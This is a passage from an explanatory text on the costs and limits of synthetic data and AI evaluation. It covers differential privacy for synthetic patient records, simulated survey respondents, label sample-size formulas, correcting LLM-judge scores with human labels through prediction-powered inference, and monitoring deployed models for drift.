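A hospital may want outside researchers to build a model that predicts which patients will have to return after an operation. It could train a generator on its patients' records and share synthetic records of people who don't exist. This reduces the cost of giving researchers access to data, but the hospital still has to pay for collecting it, because the generator learns from records of real patients whom the hospital had to examine first.

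A synthetic copy can still save money. In an invented example, legal review and secure access cost $15,000 per research team, or $150,000 for ten teams. A synthetic copy that cost $50,000 to make and check would save $100,000. Banks have the same difficulty giving outside developers data to test fraud detectors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, provides synthetic datasets for such tests in its Digital Sandbox.

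Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy, because a generator may reproduce an unusual patient almost exactly. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one patient, and let M be the process that turns records into synthetic data. For every possible set of results S, the process must satisfy

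P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including a patient can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

One way to meet this limit is to count patients of each type, add random noise to the counts, and generate records from the noisy counts. The noise for a single count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 patients at ε = 1. But realistic records require many counts, and each uses up part of the allowance. If 100 counts share an allowance of ε = 1 equally, each gets ε = 0.01 and the standard deviation grows to about 141 patients. A count of 9,000 people with high blood pressure is still accurate to within a few per cent, but a count of 12 people with a rare disease, the patients who most need protection, becomes useless.

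Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso measured this trade-off in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), testing several kinds of generator on hospital, census and other records. They simulated an attacker who already knows a person's details and wants to find out whether that person was in the original data. The attacker trains generators with and without the person's record, learns how their outputs differ, and then looks for the same differences in the published data.

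The synthetic data either failed to prevent such attacks or lost much of its usefulness. It balanced privacy and usefulness no better than older methods of anonymising records, and its effects were harder to predict because nobody could tell in advance which patterns a generator would preserve. A hospital should therefore test its synthetic data with the same attacks before releasing it, especially attacks on the records of unusual patients.

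Regulators judge synthetic evidence by how it was made and what it has to prove. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts computer simulations as part of the evidence for medical devices. Its 2023 guidance on these simulations covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, such as a calculation of the stress on a hip implant. The FDA asks the manufacturer to show that the model is credible for its intended purpose, normally by comparing it with measurements. The guidance doesn't cover models that consist only of patterns learned from data, which include most generators of patient records.

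In its January 2025 draft guidance on artificial intelligence for drugs, the FDA asks a company to state what question the model is used to answer, how much the decision depends on the model, and how serious a wrong answer would be. The company then has to supply evidence to match that risk. Some drug trials use a "synthetic control arm", which, despite the name, usually consists of real patients from earlier trials or medical records.

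Synthetic data is fundamentally limited in what it can show about patients and treatments that nobody has observed. If a new drug causes a side effect that is missing from all existing records and unknown to biologists, a generator trained on those records can't reveal it. When the records already exist, the barrier is the cost of permission and secure access. A hospital can lower that cost by running researchers' programs on its data and returning only checked results, so the researchers learn from real patients without receiving their records.

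### Asking a model instead of a customer

The depot might want to know whether customers would accept slower delivery for sturdier packaging. A language model can answer as a thousand imaginary customers for a few dollars. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested a more careful version of this method in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They gave a model extensive earlier answers from each member of a US survey panel, had it predict how that person would respond in new studies, and compared the predictions with the actual responses.

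Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged about 0.2, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. Some of the remaining variation is unpredictable because people don't always give the same answer twice. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The detailed personal histories helped the model predict how people differed from one another but did little to improve its estimates of the average answer.

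Bias limits the effective sample size of a simulated survey, as it does for the depot's renders. Suppose the model's estimate of the share of customers who prefer sturdier packaging is off by 5 percentage points (an invented figure). A real random sample has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of people. If p is about one half, that error is about 5 points when n is 100, so the simulated survey is no more accurate than a random sample of 100 real customers. The depot could still use simulated customers to find confusing questions before it pays for a real survey.

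Real answers also go out of date. Suppose the true share drifts at random by about 1 percentage point a month. A survey of 10,000 people has a sampling error of only half a point when it is new, but after a year the drift adds an error of about 3.5 points. The old survey is then worth

0.25 / (0.25/10,000 + 12 × 0.01²) ≈ 204

fresh answers. A generator that learned from the old survey has the same limitation.

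A model can learn predictable changes, such as the rush of parcels before Christmas, from past years' data. It can also look up a new postal charge if somebody connects it to the current price list. But old data contains at most hints of a future change of taste or a new kind of fraud, so a model can't reliably learn these from old data, however much it has. Fraudsters even change their methods in response to detectors that have learned the old ones.

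The depot can still spend less on keeping up with drift by asking a few customers often. If it can afford 2,400 answers a year and collects them all in January, the typical error over the year is about 2.6 percentage points, under the same assumptions about drift. Asking 200 random customers every month, and giving recent answers the right extra weight, reduces the error to about 1.8 points for the same money.

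## Measuring the result on real data

The depot needs real examples to measure how well its model works, whatever data it trains on. Suppose 8% of damaged parcels have water stains and the renderer can't draw water stains. A detector trained on the renders catches 95% of the other damaged parcels but none of the stained ones. On the belt it catches 0.92 × 95%, or 87.4%, of all damaged parcels. A rendered test set contains no stains either, so the detector scores 95% on it, however large the set is.

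Synthetic tests can also fail to show which of two models is better, as happened with two detectors in the factory-parts study. Failing a synthetic test is still a useful warning, because a detector that misses a clearly rendered tear probably has a problem.

### How many labels a test needs

If a model gets a share p of n randomly chosen examples right, the usual margin of error is z·√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting this margin equal to e, the largest acceptable error, and solving for n gives

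n = z²·p(1 − p) / e².

The depot needs about 3,460 labels (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01²) to measure an accuracy of 90% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The buyer has to guess the accuracy before measuring it, and 50% is the safest guess because it gives the largest number of labels.

| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
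| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 95% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The formula for that margin is unreliable when a model makes almost no errors, and measuring very low failure rates requires the method RAND used for self-driving cars.

If the buyer also wants a separate estimate for each type of damage or each hospital, each estimate needs its own n. The table uses prices from earlier examples: 8 cents for a crowdworker's label and $30 for an X-ray labeled by two doctors.

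| Estimates, each within 1 point | Labels | Crowd rate | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 overall | 3,460 | $277 | $103,800 |
| 5 subgroups | 17,300 | $1,384 | $519,000 |
| 20 subgroups | 69,200 | $5,536 | $2,076,000 |

Few buyers need that much precision in every subgroup. Measuring 20 subgroups to within five points takes 139 labels each, or about 2,800 in total, which is fewer than one overall estimate to within one point requires. But with 20 separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one excludes the true value is 64%. For 95% confidence in all 20 at once, z rises to about 3.02, and each subgroup needs about 330 labels.

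Rare subgroups are also expensive to find. If one parcel in a thousand is damaged and 2% of the damaged ones got soaked and dried out again, the depot would have to screen 7 million parcels to find 140 of them. At 2 cents each, that costs $140,000. It could instead soak some cartons and photograph them on the belt, then take the frequency of such damage from ordinary records and combine the results as

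overall accuracy = Σ w_g·a_g,

where w_g is the share of parcels in group g and a_g is the accuracy measured on that group.

### Correcting a model's scores with human ones

A cheaper way to test the depot's reply writer would be to have another language model, a judge, decide whether each reply is acceptable, but relying on the judge alone is risky. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes judges whose prompts included sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, measured accuracy on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, rose by 26.8 percentage points, although the answers were the same. A similar excess of rejections had no such effect. Balancing the samples removes this inflation, but the judge still gets individual answers wrong.

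Scoring more answers doesn't remove a judge's bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems using a language model's scores. The resulting 95% intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a few human labels to correct many machine scores:

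1. The judge scores a large number N of replies.
2. People label a separate random sample of n replies, and the judge scores these too.
3. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias.
4. Subtracting that bias from the judge's average on the N replies gives the corrected estimate.

If f is the judge's score and y the human one, the estimate is

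(1/N)·Σ f(xⱼ) − (1/n)·Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the first sum covers the N replies and the second the n labelled ones. The 95% margin is

1.96·√(σ²_(f−y)/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_(f−y) is the variance of the difference between the two scores and σ²_f is the variance of the judge's scores.

Suppose the judge accepts 93% of 50,000 replies. On another 500 replies, which staff also review, the judge accepts 94% and staff accept 91%. The judge's estimated bias is therefore 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 90%. If the judge wrongly accepted 20 of the 500 and wrongly rejected 5, the margin of error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 points using the 500 human labels alone.

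A poor judge can make this basic estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves the problem by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight λ, which the labelled sample determines. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. With the best weight, the variance is the human-only variance multiplied by

1 − ρ²·N/(n + N),

where ρ is the correlation between machine and human scores. With unlimited machine-scored replies, this factor is 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.36, so about 1,250 human labels do the work of 3,460.

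The depot doesn't need an unlimited supply of machine-scored replies. With ten per human label, it would need about 1,450 human labels, and with twenty, about 1,350. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) also found in simulations that the benefit levelled off at about 10 to 20 machine-scored examples per label.

### Working out the correlation

For yes-or-no scores, Chen and colleagues calculate ρ from two error rates. Let p be the share of replies that are truly acceptable, s the share of those that the judge accepts, and t the share of unacceptable replies that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share q = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p) of all replies, and

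ρ² = (s·p − p·q)² / [p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)].

If 90% of replies are good, a judge that accepts 98% of the good ones and rejects 82% of the bad ones has ρ = 0.8 and agrees with people on 96.4% of replies. The judge in the example with 500 labels agreed with staff on 95%, but its ρ was only 0.66, which reduces the number of labels needed by about 43%. A small difference in agreement can therefore make a large difference to the cost of labelling.

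Rare outcomes are even harder to measure. Suppose a vision model catches 95% of damaged parcels and correctly passes 99% of intact ones. If one parcel in a thousand is damaged, most of the parcels the model flags are intact, and ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human labels, is about 0.08. Using the model to estimate the share of damaged parcels would save only about 8% of the human labels.

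Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in medical data. To detect a chosen difference, a study of pancreatic cell types needed 785 expert labels without model predictions and 306 with them. In a study of average blood pressure, predictions cut the number of measurements needed from 187 to 142. For melanoma, which appeared in 1.8% of skin images, they cut the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296, even though the model ranked images by risk fairly well.

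The basic form of the method also requires the labelled examples to come from the same source as the machine-scored ones. If staff label only the replies that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong for the rest. With fewer than about 25 labels, the margins of error become unreliable.

### The factor-of-two limit

Better statistics can't make up for a weak judge. For right-or-wrong scores and randomly chosen human labels, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can at most halve the number of labels, from 3,460 to 1,730 in the depot's case.

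For example, suppose the judge checks 1,000 replies, 100 of them bad, and rejects all the bad ones along with 100 good ones. It is right 90% of the time, as often as the reply writer, but half of its rejections are mistakes. Its ρ² is 0.44, so the depot would still need about 1,920 labels. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but it saves no labels.

A weak judge used without correction can rank models backwards. This happens, for example, on a yes-or-no test when the judge's answers serve as the answer key and each model gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer disagrees with the key and counts as an error, so the best model comes last. Correcting the scores fixes the ranking, but in this situation the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a ninth.

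The savings in experiments were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies. With yes-or-no scores, the judges reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Larger savings are possible when the judge is clearly better at judging than the model is at its task. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε below 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. At ρ = 0.8, human labels go 2.78 times as far, which requires a judge that makes at most 72% as many errors as the model. A depot that uses a small, cheap model to write replies could meet this condition by using a leading model as the judge. If the depot already writes replies with the best available model, it may have no better judge.

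Judging can also be easier than doing the task. A judge with access to the parcel's tracking record can check a delivery date that the reply writer had to work out from a confused email. Parts of the test that can be checked exactly, such as whether a load is within a van's weight limit, need no human labels.

The limit also applies to crowdworkers' labels. If they misread X-rays as often as the diagnostic model does, their labels can at most halve the number of labels needed from doctors.

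### Dividing the budget

The buyer still has to decide what share of the examples to send to people. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best fixed share. Let c_h be the price of a human score, c_g the price of a machine score, V the variance of the human scores, and M the average squared difference between the two. Then

share = √[(c_g/c_h) · M/(V − M)].

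If M is greater than V·c_h/(c_h + c_g), the judge isn't worth using and people should score everything.

For the depot's replies, V is 0.09. The judge with ρ = 0.8 is wrong on 3.6% of them, so M is 0.036. If a human score costs $1 and a machine score costs 1 cent (invented prices), the best share of replies for people to score is 8.2%. Getting within one percentage point then takes machine scores on about 19,000 replies, which cost $190, and human scores on about 1,550 of those replies, for a total of about $1,740. Human scores alone would cost $3,460.

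At $30 per human score, the best share of examples for humans to score drops to 1.5%. The total is about $43,400 instead of $103,800, but the buyer needs almost 95,000 real examples for the judge to score. A hospital may not have that many X-rays.

The chance of human review can also vary between examples. People should review more of the examples the judge is likely to get wrong, with each example's chance of review proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. They should review every example whose expected error is above a certain threshold. Dividing each correction by the example's chance of review, as in the label reviews described earlier, keeps the average unbiased.

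Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on comparisons between two chatbots, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. For the same precision, the method needed about 40% of the budget of using the expensive rater throughout. But both raters were language models, and the settings came from earlier comparisons of other chatbots. When the researchers first had to buy 200 expensive scores to find the settings, the gains were smaller. On a question-answering task with human labels, varying the share by example was only slightly better than the best fixed share, because the judge's confidence did not predict its errors well. A depot without past data could therefore start with a fixed share.

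Asking the judge for probabilities also provides more information than asking for yes-or-no answers, which are the same whether the judge is 51% or 99% sure. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three language models give a probability for each category in collections of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They used these probabilities to estimate relationships, such as how hate speech differed between platforms.

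The probabilities beat single labels in all nine comparisons with human correction, but in only five without it. With correction, they saved 5.7% to 11.9% of the human labels on the news sentences, 6.8% to 11.1% on the protest reports, and between nothing and 5.7% on the comments. The study didn't measure a model's accuracy, and the savings may differ on that measure. But the probabilities cost almost nothing to collect, and a buyer who stores only the top label can't recover them later.

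### From the first test to monitoring

The depot should collect a small real test set before it pays for any training data. About 140 labels are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within five points.

The next step is to train pilot detectors on different mixtures of photographs and renders. Comparing them takes far fewer photographs if they are all tested on the same ones. Suppose two detectors are each about 90% accurate, and one is right and the other wrong on 6% of the photographs. Measuring the difference between them to within one point takes about 2,300 shared photographs, or 6,900 for each detector if they have separate test sets. In Gao and colleagues' six translation datasets, separate test sets raised the variance of human-only comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%.

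An LLM judge may be more lenient towards one model than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that works for one model may not work for another. Humans should therefore label some answers from both models.

The winning detector's score also overstates its accuracy. If the depot tries 20 equally good detectors on 500 photographs, luck alone will put the best score up to 2.5 points above the true accuracy on average. The depot should keep a second set of real photographs that nobody uses until the choice is final.

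A team should measure results for each subgroup before release, starting with the groups where a mistake would do the most harm. If an automated judge helps score the results, each group needs its own human labels, because the judge's bias can vary between groups. For example, it might accept nearly every polite reply, even those that promise a refund the depot doesn't offer.

After release, the depot should keep labelling a random sample of real cases. About 250 labels a month would give it an 80% chance of detecting, in any given month, that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each month. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. About 400 labels a month would reduce the monthly risk to 1% and the yearly risk to 11%.

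Random samples work poorly for rare damage. If the detector misses five damaged parcels among 100,000 in a week, checking 2,000 of the parcels it passed has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Customer complaints will reveal more of the misses, but not damage that nobody reports.

Developers also use judges for continuous monitoring, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most systems either treat the verdicts as true or apply rough corrections. A fall in the scores might mean that the reply writer has got worse or that the provider has updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) is about telling these two causes apart. The depot can check for a changed judge by having it rescore the same few hundred old replies every month. If those scores change, the judge has changed, and staff need to label new replies before anyone relies on the correction again.
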